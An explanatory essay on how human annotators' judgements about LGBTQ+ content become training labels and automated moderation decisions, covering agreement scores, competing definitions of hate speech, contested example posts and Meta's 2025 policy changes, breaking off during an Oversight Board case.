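# Labelling content about sexual and gender minorities for automated moderation: who decides what is hateful, and whose judgements are encoded

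## How does a human judgement become an automated moderation decision?

Content moderation is deciding which posts an online platform leaves up, which it removes and which it shows to fewer people. The large platforms carry billions of posts, far more than people could read, so software now makes many of these decisions. For rules about hateful content, the software is often a classifier, which takes in a post and returns a label, or a score such as the probability that the post is hateful. Engineers derive the classifier's rule from thousands of examples instead of writing it out. People known as annotators have already marked each example as hateful or harmless.

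Those marks are hard to agree on when the posts concern lesbian, gay, bisexual, transgender and other queer people. ("LGBTQ+ people" and "queer people" are both umbrella terms, though some people they cover reject the word "queer".) A word that is an insult from a stranger may be a greeting between two gay friends. One reader can see a sentence about who may use which changing room as hate speech, while another sees it as an ordinary political or religious opinion. The annotator still has to pick a label, and several other people make their own choices before that label affects anyone's post.

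An invented post makes the steps easier to follow:

> Drag story hour at the library on Saturday. Old queens corrupting the youth again. Bring glitter.

Drag is a stage art in which performers, many of them gay men, exaggerate femininity or masculinity. At a drag story hour, they read picture books to children. Suppose one of the performers wrote the post as a joke about what opponents of such events say. An opponent could have written the same words and meant them, using the glitter to sneer.

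### From a post to a label

The post first has to get into a dataset. Hate speech is rare in any random sample (Fortuna, Domínguez and colleagues, 2022, *Directions for NLP Practices Applied to Online Hate Speech Detection*), so dataset builders look where they expect to find more of it, often by searching for slurs and other keywords. This skews the dataset towards explicit abuse. The research team or company building the dataset chooses the keywords. Here the list includes "queens", which is the only reason the post is collected. If the list had contained only harsher words, no annotator would have seen the post.

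The same team writes the guidelines, which tell annotators what each label means. (On a platform, policy staff write the underlying rules.) Bhandari (2023), in *On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection*, works through the choices for an imagined dataset about hate against sexual minorities. A central choice is how far annotators should use their own judgement. Under prescriptive guidelines, they apply a single view of what "hateful" means, set out in rules and reference examples. Under descriptive guidelines, they give their own opinion, and Bhandari's sample question begins "In your opinion". Bhandari would use prescriptive guidelines to build a moderation system and descriptive ones to study how opinions differ. Of the 22 public datasets that Bhandari compares, 18 lean prescriptive.

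The drag post is still hard to label under a prescriptive rule. The rule "Mark as hateful any text that links LGBTQ+ people with harm to children" covers it. But if the rule adds "unless the author is plainly joking", an annotator who gets the joke may not mark the post as hateful.

The next step is to hire annotators. Researchers often use crowd-working websites, which Fortuna and colleagues criticise for supplying people with little regard to their expertise or their social and cultural background. Companies tend to outsource the work. *The Repost* (2026), a newsletter on misinformation from RMIT, an Australian university, reports that annotation often goes to poorer countries such as Ghana and India. It cites a 2023 *Time* investigation which found that Kenyan contractors earned less than $2 an hour labelling extreme material for an earlier ChatGPT model. Annotators typically see little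 besides the text. They cannot see a profile picture of the author in full make-up, or ask the author what the post meant, so they have to guess at the intention and at the effect on readers.

Three annotators read the drag post. One recognises the joke and marks it harmless. The other two see "queens" beside "corrupting the youth" and mark it hateful.

The dataset builders now need a rule for turning three answers into one, a step called aggregation. Twelve of the 22 datasets in Bhandari's comparison used a majority vote. Google's Perspective API, a widely used toxicity classifier, was instead trained on the share of annotators who found a text toxic, so a text that three out of ten found toxic got 0.3. The drag post would get 0.67 under that scheme. Under a majority vote, it is labelled "hateful", and the label doesn't record the dissenting answer. This label becomes the post's ground truth,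 which everyone who later uses the dataset treats as correct.

### What an agreement score measures

Before anyone uses the labels, the dataset builders usually check how much the annotators agreed. The raw percentage of agreement makes annotators look more consistent than they are, because two people will often agree by chance.

Take two annotators and 100 posts about drag events. Both mark 10 posts hateful and both mark 80 harmless. They split on the other 10, five each way. They agree on 90 posts out of 100, which sounds excellent. But each of them used the label "hateful" 15 times. Two people who scattered 15 such labels at random would both say "hateful" on about 2.25% of the posts (0.15 × 0.15) and both say "harmless" on about 72.25% (0.85 × 0.85). They would agree 74.5% of the time without reading a word. Cohen's kappa, the usual measure for two annotators, takes the agreement above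 chance and divides it by the most that was available above chance:

κ = (0.90 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745) ≈ 0.61

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the level of agreement expected by chance. Krippendorff's alpha is a similar measure that can handle larger groups of annotators and missing answers. The lower figure gives a more accurate picture here, because the two annotators agreed on only half of the 20 posts that at least one of them called hateful.

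The same raw agreement can give different values of kappa. Weber, Wang and colleagues had a second reader recode 11 of the papers in *Queer NLP*, their 2026 survey of research on language technology and queer people. They report raw agreement of about 90% both on whether a paper involved the people affected and on whether it dealt with overlapping forms of disadvantage, but kappa was 0.79 for the first question and 0.62 for the second. A single disagreement among the 11 papers is enough to produce either value. At the same raw agreement, kappa is lower when nearly all the answers are the same, because chance alone would then produce more agreement.

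A high agreement score does not show that the labels are right. Fortuna and colleagues give the example of three annotators who all believe that cats are better than dogs. Their agreement is a perfect 1.0, but this shows only that they share an opinion. Similarly, if the annotator who got the joke in the drag post were replaced by a third who missed it, agreement would become perfect, but the post's meaning would not change. A blunt guideline can also raise agreement without making the labels more accurate. The rule "Mark every post that mentions both queens and young people as hateful" is easy to apply, so annotators who followed it would agree almost completely.

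Bhandari argues that with a strict enough codebook, outsiders with no experience of the abuse can do the labelling, because the rules will keep their labels consistent. That is reasonable if the rules are good, but the agreement score cannot show whether they are.

A low agreement score is more informative than a high one because it means the annotators did not apply a common standard, whether through carelessness, vague guidelines or a real difference of opinion. Fortuna and colleagues note that agreement on hate speech is often very low, and that researchers commonly treat one label as correct anyway.

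### From a label to a removed post

In training, the classifier receives the text of the drag post and the label 1, for "hateful", but not the two-to-one vote or the author's profession. It computes a score, say 0.2. The training procedure treats the whole gap of 0.8 as the classifier's mistake and adjusts the classifier's internal numbers so that similar wording will score higher. The procedure cannot change the label. This is why Fortuna and colleagues write that labels work as facts for a model, which has no means of verifying or contesting them.

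One odd label has little effect among thousands of others. But if annotators regularly mistake camp irony for hostility, the classifier will learn to do the same, and the standard test will not reveal the problem. Engineers test a classifier by counting how often its answers match the annotators' labels on posts held back from training. Because those labels contain the same misreading, a classifier that repeats it is scored as correct, and one that labels the drag post harmless is scored as wrong.

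Some weeks later another performer advertises a show in much the same words, and the classifier gives the post a score of 0.83. The score alone does not determine what happens to the post. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) describes two separate parts at the company, which owns Facebook and Instagram: a model predicts whether a post is hate speech, and a different system determines whether to delete the post, demote it (show it to fewer people) or send it to a human reviewer. The company sets the score thresholds that link the prediction to the action. Suppose this platform deletes posts that score above 0.9, demotes those between 0.8 and 0.9, and sends those between 0.6 and 0.8 to a reviewer. The performer's post stays up, but hardly anyone sees it. If a manager lowers the deletion threshold to 0.8, the platform deletes the post, even though neither the written policy nor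 the classifier has changed.

If the score had been 0.75, a person would have reviewed the notice, though perhaps not soon. Meta ranks posts for review by factors that include how fast they are spreading and how likely they are to break the rules, and a notice about a library event is not spreading fast. Meta also uses each reviewer decision to train its technology, so a tired reviewer's hasty judgement of "hateful" becomes a training label too.

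Automated moderation can make two kinds of mistake. Over-moderation means removing, hiding or penalising speech that the platform should have left alone (a false positive). Under-moderation means leaving up abuse that the platform should have acted on (a false negative). Moving a threshold reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other. For example, if 50 of 1,000 posts about drag events are abusive, a cautious threshold might catch 25 of the 50 and remove 10 harmless posts, while a stricter one might catch 40 and remove 60 harmless posts.

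Both counts depend on the ground truth, though. The platform may well count deleting the performer's joke as a correct removal, because annotators labelled posts of that kind "hateful". When annotators share a misreading, the error rate excludes the over-moderation it causes, and adjusting the threshold will not reveal it.

### Language models and the human yardstick

Large language models have recently taken over much of this work. These are programs trained on vast amounts of text that can check whether a post breaks a written policy. Meta (2026) announced in March that it would introduce more advanced AI systems over the next few years and rely less on outside firms, while keeping people for the most serious decisions, such as appeals over disabled accounts. By June, language models had replaced half of the company's human review requests, according to a *Financial Times* report cited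 in heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026).

Human labels are still used both to train the models and to test them. The same report says that Meta trained the models partly on reviewers' decisions in past appeals. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) says that the company compares each system's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers before letting it act. If those reviewers misclassify drag humour, a model that makes the same mistakes will pass that comparison.

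Accounts differ on how well the newer systems work. Meta says they make 13% fewer mistakes than humans on average and find 10% more violations. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that employees told the *Guardian* the systems miss nuance, particularly outside English, and wrongly remove posts. Both accounts could be true, because the average over all violations can improve while results for a small, difficult category get worse. The gains that Meta broke down by subject in March were for scams, impersonation and sexual solicitation, not hate speech.

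### How the research field has treated queer people

The survey by Weber and colleagues gives a rough picture of the research behind these tools. They searched the main archive of natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human language, and found 86 papers that engage explicitly with queer people. About 77% of the papers study English. Most point out a bias in an existing system, and far fewer try to repair one. Several report that classifiers are more likely to rate a post "toxic" if it contains words like "gay", "trans" or "queer", even when the author uses them neutrally or warmly, and that classifiers miss abuse that avoids such words.

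Three of the 15 papers on classifying text, a group that includes hate speech detection, involved queer people in the work. In the other groups of papers, too, researchers mostly used lists of identity terms and automatic metrics instead of asking anyone. According to the survey, some queer people would not want a better label and object to any system that sorts them into categories.

These counts cover a single archive, so they may miss work in Spanish, Italian and Portuguese, which often appears at other venues. That work includes projects on reclaimed slurs (insults that members of the targeted group now use among themselves without contempt). The figure of three in fifteen measures who took part, and the survey did not test whether the labels in those three papers were any better.

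The authors all belong to Queer in AI, an advocacy and research network. They describe "gender-critical" rhetoric as overtly harmful to queer users and report that classifiers typically miss it. Gender-critical writers hold that biological sex should take precedence over gender identity in some areas of law and social policy, and they regard this as legitimate argument. A classifier that leaves such posts up is under-moderating by the survey's standard but working correctly by theirs. Testing the classifier cannot settle the disagreement, because each side would label the test set differently.

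## What makes a post hateful, and what makes it supportive?

The two sides in the dispute over gender-critical posts use the word "hateful" differently, so they disagree before anyone trains a classifier. As Brown explains in *What Is Hate Speech?* (2017), American legal scholars coined the term "hate speech" in the late 1980s for racist speech that left victims with too little legal redress. The term has since entered everyday politics, where progressives mostly use it for attacks on minorities. Many religious and political conservatives see that use as an attempt to shut down debate, and some now apply the term to attacks on conservatives.

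### Three accounts of hateful speech

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hate Speech* follows the legal scholar Robert Post in grouping definitions by the harm that speech causes, the ideas it conveys, the words it contains and its effect on people's dignity. Either a performer or an opponent could have written the drag post ("Old queens corrupting the youth again. Bring glitter."). Three accounts from this literature lead to different labels for it.

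On the simplest account, a post is hateful when it expresses its author's hatred. The performer's version is then harmless, and the opponent's is hateful if the opponent despises drag performers. This account fits the name "hate speech" and allows for jokes. But people can degrade others without hating them. A politician with gay friends might spread a rumour about gay teachers just to win votes. Brown argues that hatred, whether as an emotion or as an attitude, is not an essential part of hate speech. The word "expresses" is also ambiguous, since it could mean that the speech reveals the speaker's state of mind or that it is likely to stir up hostility in an audience.

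On the harm account, whether speech is hateful depends on what it does to the people it targets. The philosopher Susan Brison, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, counts speech as hate speech if it vilifies people for a characteristic such as race or sexual orientation and also abuses them face to face, creates a hostile or intimidating environment, or libels the whole group. Other writers describe fear, stress and a slow withdrawal from public life as people change their behaviour to avoid more abuse. On this account, the drag post is hateful if an opponent puts it on the library's page and frightened performers cancel, but not if it is shared among the performer's own followers, where it hurts nobody.

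Annotators have to guess at such effects, and their guesses depend heavily on tone. The encyclopedia compares "Arabs out of France" with the milder "Only French Nationals should occupy France". Both say much the same thing, but only the first is obviously intimidating. "Keep drag queens away from our kids" and "Libraries should book other performers for children's events" differ in a similar way.

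On the third account, a post is hateful if its public meaning degrades a group. The best-known version comes from the political philosopher Jeremy Waldron, who defines hate speech as speech that undermines people's "basic social standing", their recognition as equals with the same rights as everyone else. He compares its effect to a slow-acting poison that builds up word by word. This is also a kind of harm, but it does not depend on whether a particular reader felt hurt. *Dignity, Harm, and Hate Speech* (Simpson, 2013) describes Waldron as looking beyond the immediate victims to the social structures that keep a whole group's status low. The philosopher Mary Kate McGowan compares some hate speech to a "Whites Only" sign at a hotel, which discriminates regardless of what the owner feels or how the guests react.

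The public meaning of the drag post depends on an old accusation that gay men corrupt children. An opponent who puts the sentence on a placard outside the library is repeating that accusation, while the performer who posts it in their feed, next to a photograph of themselves in a sequinned gown, is making fun of it. An annotator who sees only the sentence cannot tell the two uses apart.

According to the encyclopedia, a dignity-based definition like Waldron's may make hate speech hard to tell apart from contentious political speech, because many political arguments are about which rights a group should have and so touch on its standing. This problem matters a great deal for LGBTQ+ topics. One remedy is to rely on a society's norms about what counts as outrageous, but this gives a minority with little influence over those norms little say in what counts as an attack on it.

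A rule that flags slurs misses hateful posts that contain none, such as "Arabs out of France", and wrongly flags reclaimed slurs. Brown concludes that "hate speech" covers a family of overlapping cases with no single feature in common. If so, dataset builders have to choose a definition and defend it, because they cannot look up the correct one.

### What annotators receive instead

Many dataset builders don't define hate speech themselves. Wang, Caines and Hutchings (2025), in *Web(er) of Hate*, examined 135 datasets of hateful and abusive text. For 71 of them, the builders adopted someone else's definition; for 41, they stated their own; and for 23, they reported none. Among the reported definitions, 60% specified the characteristics that hate speech attacks, such as religion or sexual orientation, and only 36% referred to intent.

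Shah, Shiwakoti and colleagues (2024), in *MemeCLIP*, did write guidelines of their own. Their dataset, PrideMM, contains 5,063 memes, posters and infographics about the LGBTQ+ movement, which they gathered from Facebook, Twitter and Reddit. Annotators decided whether each image was hateful and, if so, whether it targeted an individual, a community, an organisation or nothing in particular. They also recorded its stance towards the movement and whether its creator meant it to be funny. (Whether the annotator laughed did not count.)

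Annotators applied the hate label to images that intentionally conveyed hateful sentiment, but not to strong disagreement that avoided offensive language. This is close to the attitude account, with word choice treated as evidence of the attitude. But Shah and colleagues describe hateful content as containing "genuine elements of hate speech", which is circular. An annotator who is unsure whether a rude joke about pronouns is genuine hate speech has to use their own definition.

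It therefore matters who the annotators were, and the paper describes them in two ways. The annotation section describes five experienced annotators, well versed in computational linguistics, with a prior understanding of the movement and of memes. The ethics section describes them as Indian university students aged 20 to 25 who were familiar with Pride. Both descriptions can be true, though the first suggests specialists and the second a fairly narrow part of the public. Neither section gives the annotators' sexual orientation or gender identity.

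The annotators' agreement on hate rose from a kappa of 0.66 in the first trial to 0.74 in the final phase, after the team revised the guidelines. Shah and colleagues take the rise as evidence that the procedure worked. However, the annotators labelled the last batch of 50 images while discussing the guidelines and revising them until they reached a consensus. Some of the rise probably comes from these discussions, and the 0.74 may not describe how they would label thousands of images alone. Agreement can fall after a trial. *QUEEREOTYPES* (Cignarella, Sanguinetti and colleagues, 2024), which describes an Italian project, reports a kappa for hate speech of 0.73 when three linguists labelled 60 Facebook posts, and 0.63 when two linguists went on to label 8,384.

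Other researchers defined hatefulness through examples. Chakravarthi, Priyadharshini and colleagues (2021), in *Dataset for Identification of Homophobia and Transophobia in Multilingual YouTube Comments*, collected 15,141 comments in English, Tamil and a mixture of the two. They divided hostile comments into homophobic derogation, homophobic threats, transphobic derogation and transphobic threats. They labelled the rest as counter speech (a calm rebuttal of abuse), hope speech (encouragement or reassurance) or neither. The annotators all identified as LGBT+ or allies. They were hard to find because even Tamil speakers in Europe and the United States worried that people would assume they were LGBT+ if they helped.

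Chakravarthi and colleagues asked annotators to mark a comment as homophobic or transphobic if it resembled the examples in the guidelines. Matching examples is easier than applying a theory, but a poor example can cause annotators to mislabel comments. The list of insults to transgender people includes "drag" and "cross-dresser" alongside obvious slurs, so an annotator who followed it could mark any announcement of a drag story hour as transphobic. The team also discussed disagreements in an online meeting and discarded any comment on which the annotators still could not agree, so the published dataset lacks the comments that would have tested the definitions hardest.

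In *Read as You See*, Pan, Quan and colleagues (2025) wrote guidelines for language models instead of people. One program describes a meme in words, and a language model then uses the description and a list of rules to decide whether the meme is harmful. For PrideMM, the examples of harmful content include criticising LGBTQ+ people for violating religious beliefs and "Mocking, satirizing, criticizing or questioning LGBTQ+ movements". The rules make an exception for empathetic memes told from an LGBTQ+ person's point of view.

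| Guidelines | What counts as hateful or harmful | What counts as supportive | Strong disagreement without insults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shah and colleagues (memes) | Intentional expression of hateful sentiment | Backing the movement's goals, equal rights or awareness | Not hateful; stance is "oppose" |
| Chakravarthi and colleagues (YouTube comments) | Insults, degrading claims and threats | Hope speech and counter speech | No category of its own; depends on likeness to the examples |
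| Pan and colleagues (rules for language models) | Abuse, stereotypes, mockery, religious criticism, questioning the movement | No such label; empathetic memes are harmless | Harmful |
| Cignarella and colleagues (Italian posts) | Separate labels for hate speech, offensiveness and stereotypes on Facebook | A favourable stance, labelled on tweets only | Can be an unfavourable stance without a stereotype |

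### Hostility and opposition are different things

A post's stance is whether it supports, opposes or is neutral towards a cause. In PrideMM, "oppose" covers disagreement with the movement's goals, denial of the problems that LGBTQ+ people face, and dismissal of the need for equal rights. A lesbian who thinks campaigners should never have made marriage a priority could get the same label as someone who wants her relationship outlawed. The label is useful for counting how many posts support or oppose the movement, but a platform that removed "oppose" posts would remove both people's posts.

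The totals that Shah and colleagues published show that hateful images did not always oppose the movement. Annotators marked 2,482 images as hateful and 1,696 as opposed to the movement. Even if every opposing image was also hateful, at least 786 hateful images (2,482 − 1,696), or nearly a third, must have been neutral or supportive. The guidelines' examples of hate targets suggest how this could happen. They include the novelist J.K. Rowling, a prominent critic of the trans rights movement, and Chick-fil-A, a restaurant chain that campaigners have criticised for donations to opponents of same-sex marriage. A meme that wishes Rowling dead could be hateful and still support the movement.

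Some philosophers would not call that meme hate speech, because it attacks one woman for her opinions rather than a group for what its members are, though it would still be abuse. The totals also omit the number of opposing images that the annotators judged not hateful, which would show whether the rule about strong disagreement made any difference.

Pan and colleagues bring the two questions back together. Under their rules, the language model first works out a meme's stance. The rules then list criticism and questioning among the common forms of harm, and they class calling an organisation's support for LGBTQ+ people insincere as harmful to its image. Many queer people make that complaint about banks that add a rainbow to their logos every June. With the rules, the best model agreed with PrideMM's hate labels on 71.6% of 507 test memes, up from 66.5% without them, or 26 more memes. Perhaps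 PrideMM's annotators also tended to treat criticism as hate, whatever their guideline said. But the rules also cover slurs and stereotypes, and Pan and colleagues did not test each rule separately, so the gain may have come from other rules. When a different program described the memes, the gain was only 10 memes.

Support is no easier to define. The invented post "Told Mum I'm bi today. She made pancakes" is identity speech, in which people name or express their own sexual orientation or gender identity. It would probably be "neutral" under PrideMM's guideline because it states no political goal. Chakravarthi and colleagues might count it as hope speech, for which their example is a student who writes that school was hard, college is better, and others should hang on. Their scheme also requires counter speech to be non-aggressive, which excludes someone who swears at a bully to defend a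 gay teenager.

### Four contested posts

The differences between these definitions matter most for posts that reasonable people label in opposite ways. The four posts below are invented.

A post may express religious disapproval, for example, "My church teaches that sex belongs in a marriage between a man and a woman. I won't pretend otherwise, but everyone is welcome on Sunday."

Some people consider a post hateful if it welcomes gay people but condemns gay sex on religious grounds. They point out that a straight couple can follow the teaching by marrying, while a gay couple can follow it only by giving up sex for good. They see little practical difference between condemning the conduct and condemning the person, and people have long used such teachings to justify denying gay people jobs and legal rights. Those who disagree see a sincere doctrine that also binds unmarried straight people.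 They argue that the writer shows no contempt and demands no law, and that calling the post hateful would mean applying the same label to ordinary members of many faiths.

The two sides disagree about whether a moral judgement on what people do is also a judgement on who they are. A similar question arises for religious people when their own religion is the target. *Conceptual Frontiers in the Understanding of Hate Speech* asks whether defaming a religion is the same as defaming its followers.

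The church post would be harmful under Pan and colleagues' rules but not hateful under PrideMM's. Chakravarthi and colleagues would probably call it derogation. They gave that label to a comment that God made Eve for Adam, not Steve, reasoning that it used the Bible against LGB+ people. They classed another comment, that Jesus was coming soon to destroy the country, as a threat. That label is harder to justify, because their definition requires an intention or desire to cause harm, or encouragement of violence, and the commenter was predicting divine punishment. But in a place where mobs attack gay people, a gay reader might well read the comment as a threat.

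**Sex and gender in sport or law.** "Women's races should be for people born female. Going through male puberty gives an advantage that doesn't go away."

People who defend this post say it concerns an eligibility rule and gives a reason that evidence could support or refute. They point out that sport already separates competitors by sex for fairness, and that female athletes have interests of their own. Critics answer that the rule would exclude trans women from an ordinary part of life as women, and that the post assumes they are really men. They also see it as one of thousands of similar posts, many portraying trans women as cheats, and say its harm comes partly from the accumulation. Arguments about legal sex and single-sex changing rooms divide people similarly.

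On the attitude account, the post is not hateful unless the argument is a cover for contempt. The harm and public-meaning accounts could support either label, depending on whether excluding people from a sporting category denies them equal standing. Under PrideMM's working definitions, the post would most likely count as "oppose" and "no hate". Under Pan and colleagues' definition, it could count as harmful for "questioning LGBTQ+ movements". Chakravarthi and colleagues define a transphobic threat so broadly that it includes discussing or advocating any unfavourable treatment of transgender people. Read literally, this definition covers both the post and a news report about the rule. Their examples are all about violence, though, so annotators who followed them would probably not have labelled the post a threat.

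**Deliberate misgendering.** "Anna can call himself whatever he likes. He's a man."

This post is about one person, Anna. People who call it hateful say the author knows how Anna wants to be addressed and publicly refuses, to humiliate her or to declare that her identity doesn't count. Some people who don't call it hateful believe that "he" and "man" refer to biological sex. They think the author is describing Anna accurately, and that a rule against doing so would force people to say something they believe is false. Some of them would still find it rude to say to Anna's face, or would call it harassment if the author did it every day.

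The disagreement is largely about what a pronoun means. Withholding a pronoun attacks a person's standing if the pronoun recognises their place in society, but not if it reports a fact about their body. Chakravarthi and colleagues take the first view, listing "will never be full women" as transphobic derogation and "it" as an insult. Annotators also face a practical problem, because "He was great in that film" could be deliberate misgendering, an honest mistake or a correct description, depending on who "he" is and what the writer knows.

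**A gay author's joke.** "I'm a terrible gay. I can't dance, I own three fleeces and I've never finished a musical."

Most readers would think the man is making fun of a stereotype by failing to live up to it. Others, including some gay men, are tired of such jokes, which work only if everyone remembers what gay men are supposed to be like. They may add that straight readers enjoy the stereotype and miss the irony. All three philosophical accounts support leaving the post alone, at least when the reader knows who wrote it. Some definitions go further and make harm depend on whether the speaker belongs to the group.

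The working definitions are stricter. Chakravarthi and colleagues list "Gays are always camp" as an example of homophobic derogation, and the joke depends on that idea. Pan and colleagues tell their models not to assume that a meme is light-hearted, because models tend to interpret memes too charitably. That instruction could make a model more likely to label the joke hateful, although the exception for empathetic memes could prevent this.

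### Hate and offence

Cercas Curry, Abercrombie and Talat (2024), in *Subjective Isms?*, argue that researchers create some of this disagreement by confusing hate with offence. Offence is an individual reaction. Burning an American flag is more likely to offend an American than a European, and neither is mistaken. Homophobia, sexism and racism, which they call "isms", rest on stereotypes that a society shares, and a researcher can catalogue those stereotypes without asking whether a given reader minds them. Cercas Curry and colleagues conclude that a statement is hate speech if it contains a stereotype, regardless of how many readers it offends.

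A post can be prejudiced and inoffensive at once. "Gay men are such good listeners, every girl needs one" is meant as a compliment, and many annotators would let it pass, although it treats gay men as accessories. A filthy joke about a straight couple, on the other hand, may offend many readers without attacking any group. Cercas Curry and colleagues therefore recommend labelling prejudice and offensiveness separately, and suggest asking annotators whether a post refers to a stereotype about a group. They also separate both questions from the decision to remove a post, which depends on context. For example, a scholar of swearing may need to quote a slur that would be out of place in a public debate.

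Cignarella and colleagues labelled offensiveness, hate speech and stereotypes separately in the Italian Facebook posts, which allows a rough check of how they overlap. Of the 2,888 posts in the final set, 517 were at least weakly offensive and 224 were hate speech, so at least 293 were offensive but not hateful. This supports the distinction between offence and hate. Only 152 posts contained a stereotype, so at least 72 of the hateful posts had none. The annotators evidently did not use stereotypes as the test of hate. Such a test could miss a post that says only "I hope you all die".

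If offence is personal and hate is cultural, annotators should agree more about hate. They did in the trial with 60 posts, where kappa was 0.73 for hate speech and 0.49 for offensiveness. Over the full set, however, kappa was 0.63 for hate speech and 0.65 for offensiveness. Two linguists who have discussed their guidelines can evidently learn to agree about offence as well, though this is little evidence of how much ordinary readers would agree.

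The stereotype test also has trouble with the contested posts. The drag post and the joke about musicals both refer to a stereotype in order to mock it, so annotators would also have to judge whether the author endorses it. And the test works best where a society already recognises a belief as a stereotype. Cercas Curry and colleagues say that a speaker's culture and period determine the ground truth, but many societies are divided on whether a trans woman is a woman. A gender-critical writer regards "trans women are male" as a plain fact, while many trans people regard it as the central prejudice against them. The paper accepts that norms are fuzzy at the edges and calls for continuing negotiation with the communities concerned, which leaves open whether gender-critical people count as one of those communities.

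### Collecting beliefs or imposing one

Dataset builders can respond to this kind of division with descriptive guidelines, which collect annotators' own beliefs, or with prescriptive ones, which impose a single belief. Röttger and colleagues set out this choice in 2022, as Wang and colleagues and Cercas Curry and colleagues both recount. The choice changes what a label means. If 100 people read the post about women's races and answered the descriptive question "Do you find this hateful?", 40 might say yes and 60 no. Neither answer would be an error, because each label records the annotator's opinion.

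Under the prescriptive rule "Mark as hateful any call to exclude trans people from an activity", all 100 annotators should mark the post as hateful, including the 60 who disagree, but under the rule "Do not mark arguments about eligibility unless they contain an insult", none of them should. A label that departs from the rule counts as a mistake, so whoever wrote the rule, rather than the annotators, makes the moral decision.

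Cercas Curry and colleagues object to the descriptive approach for hate speech because it treats every position on racism or sexism as equally valid and ignores which groups a society already marginalises. They would prefer labels based on agreed social norms, but admit that a complete set of rules may be impossible to write. Wang and colleagues are more doubtful that rules can settle the matter. Rules reduce variation but can still reflect the values of the people who write them. They also go out of date, and Meta and X have both changed their policies on transphobic speech. Wang and colleagues want researchers to state their own value judgements openly so that others can decide whether to accept them.

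PrideMM mixes the two approaches. Its annotators followed detailed guidelines and worked towards consensus, as in a prescriptive project, but had to use their own idea of genuine hate. Users of the dataset cannot tell whether a given label reflects the guidelines or an annotator's belief.

Researchers continue to use these labels as the correct answers. Sharma and Patil (2026), in *MemeTAG*, train and test a new classifier on them. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learn Before You Judge*, call them "gold labels" and report that their best model matches them on 80.3% of test memes. They describe PrideMM as a dataset about "LGBTQ+-related stances", but their task is to sort its memes into hateful and benign.

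Their method also relies most heavily on the dataset's labels where they are probably least reliable. In the last stage of training, Xu and colleagues select the memes about which the model is least confident and train it to prefer the dataset's label to the opposite one. Some of those memes will be unclear only to a machine, but people are likely to disagree about others too. An earlier stage trains the model on background explanations of each meme, which another program writes after receiving the label. If an annotator mistook a drag performer's joke for hatred, that program would try to explain why the joke was hateful.

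## Who writes the definitions that platforms and states enforce?

A research team can choose its own definition of hate, as Shah and colleagues did for PrideMM, but a platform's reviewers have to apply the company's definition, which can change overnight. Under Meta's rules, a reviewer was right to remove the post "Gay people are mentally ill" in December 2024 but wrong to remove it after 7 January 2025. Older training labels that marked such posts as hateful also became wrong by Meta's standard, even though the annotators had not misread the posts.

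### What Meta changed in January 2025

On that day Meta renamed its hate speech policy *Hateful Conduct* and rewrote much of it. The current text covers Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Meta still lists sexual orientation and gender identity as protected characteristics and still bans "direct attacks" on people because of them, while generally allowing attacks on concepts and institutions. But it changed what counts as an attack. The posts in this table are invented.

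| Post | Before 7 January 2025 | Wording in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| "Gay people are mentally ill" | Banned as a statement of inferiority | Allowed |
| "A trans person is an 'it'" | Banned as dehumanising | Ban deleted |
| "There's no such thing as a trans person" | Banned as denying a group's existence | Ban deleted |
| "I'm a homophobe and proud of it" | Banned as an expression of contempt | Ban deleted |
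| "Keep trans women out of women's toilets" | Allowed only if an internal Meta team approved it | Allowed |
| "Scripture says gay men shouldn't teach" | Banned as economic exclusion | Allowed |
| "Gay men are paedophiles" | Banned | Banned |
| "Trans people are vermin" | Banned | Banned |

Meta's exception for claims of mental illness applies only to gender and sexual orientation, so users may not say that Catholics are mentally ill. Meta still requires a gay man who calls himself by a slur to make his intention clear, and warns that it may otherwise remove the post. Before 2025, it set the same condition for posts that excluded people from a space because of their gender, but it has since dropped the condition for those posts.

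Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, and Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, defended the changes on free-speech grounds. They said that people should be able to say on Meta's platforms what they can say on television or in Congress, and that gender identity and immigration are frequent subjects of political debate. Zuckerberg also referred to "recent elections", according to Fortune (2025). The free-speech group FIRE welcomed the changes and pointed to Meta's admission that 10–20% of the millions of removals it makes each day may be mistakes.

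That error rate is a good reason to enforce rules more carefully. It does little to justify allowing claims that gay people are mentally ill, because a reviewer who removed such a claim under the old rule was applying it correctly. The comparison with Congress is more relevant, but it would also justify allowing insults about religion, which Meta still bans.

Critics objected to the content and wording of the changes. GLAAD, a US organisation that campaigns on how the media treat LGBTQ+ people, attacked the new permission to use insulting language in debates about transgender rights and homosexuality. OpenGlobalRights' *Zuckerberg's "updated" recipe for Meta* calls the changes a serious threat to human rights. In its petition *Meta*, the LGBT+ campaign group All Out asks the company to reverse them and reports a survey in which 92% of LGBT+ users felt less safe afterwards. All Out ran the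 survey with GLAAD and another campaign group while all three were campaigning against the changes. The survey measured how safe people felt, not how much abuse they received.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, had a more mixed response. EFF (2025) welcomed Meta's admission that automated flagging causes mistakes, and noted that some of those mistakes had heavily censored LGBTQ+ content. It hoped that the lighter moderation would apply to everyone and not only to controversial American topics. EFF also signed All Out's petition. These positions are compatible, because a group can want Meta to delete fewer posts by queer people and still keep its ban on calling them mentally ill.

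Other platforms have revised similar rules. X dropped its explicit ban on deliberately misgendering trans people in 2023. The following year it began making such posts less visible, but only where local law requires this and the person targeted has complained. In early 2025 YouTube removed "gender identity and expression" from its public list of protected groups, but said the edit was routine and enforcement had not changed. If that is right, the public list became a less complete guide to what YouTube's reviewers do.

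### When the rule is sound and the reviewers get it wrong

Users who disagree with Meta's decision on a post can appeal to the Oversight Board, a body of outside experts that Meta set up in 2020. Meta has to obey the Board's ruling on the post, but it can reject the Board's policy recommendations. In its main cases on queer content before 2025, the Board mostly accepted Meta's written rules and criticised how the company applied them.

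The Oversight Board's *Reclaiming Arabic words* (2022) concerned an Instagram account about queer Arab culture. In November 2021 its owner posted pictures of Arabic words that people use to insult effeminate men, with a caption saying the aim was to reclaim them. Five reviewers, all fluent in Arabic, assessed the post in turn. The first left it up, the second removed it, the third restored it, the fourth removed it again and the fifth upheld the removal. If they had been annotators labelling training data by majority vote, the post would have been labelled hateful by three votes to two.

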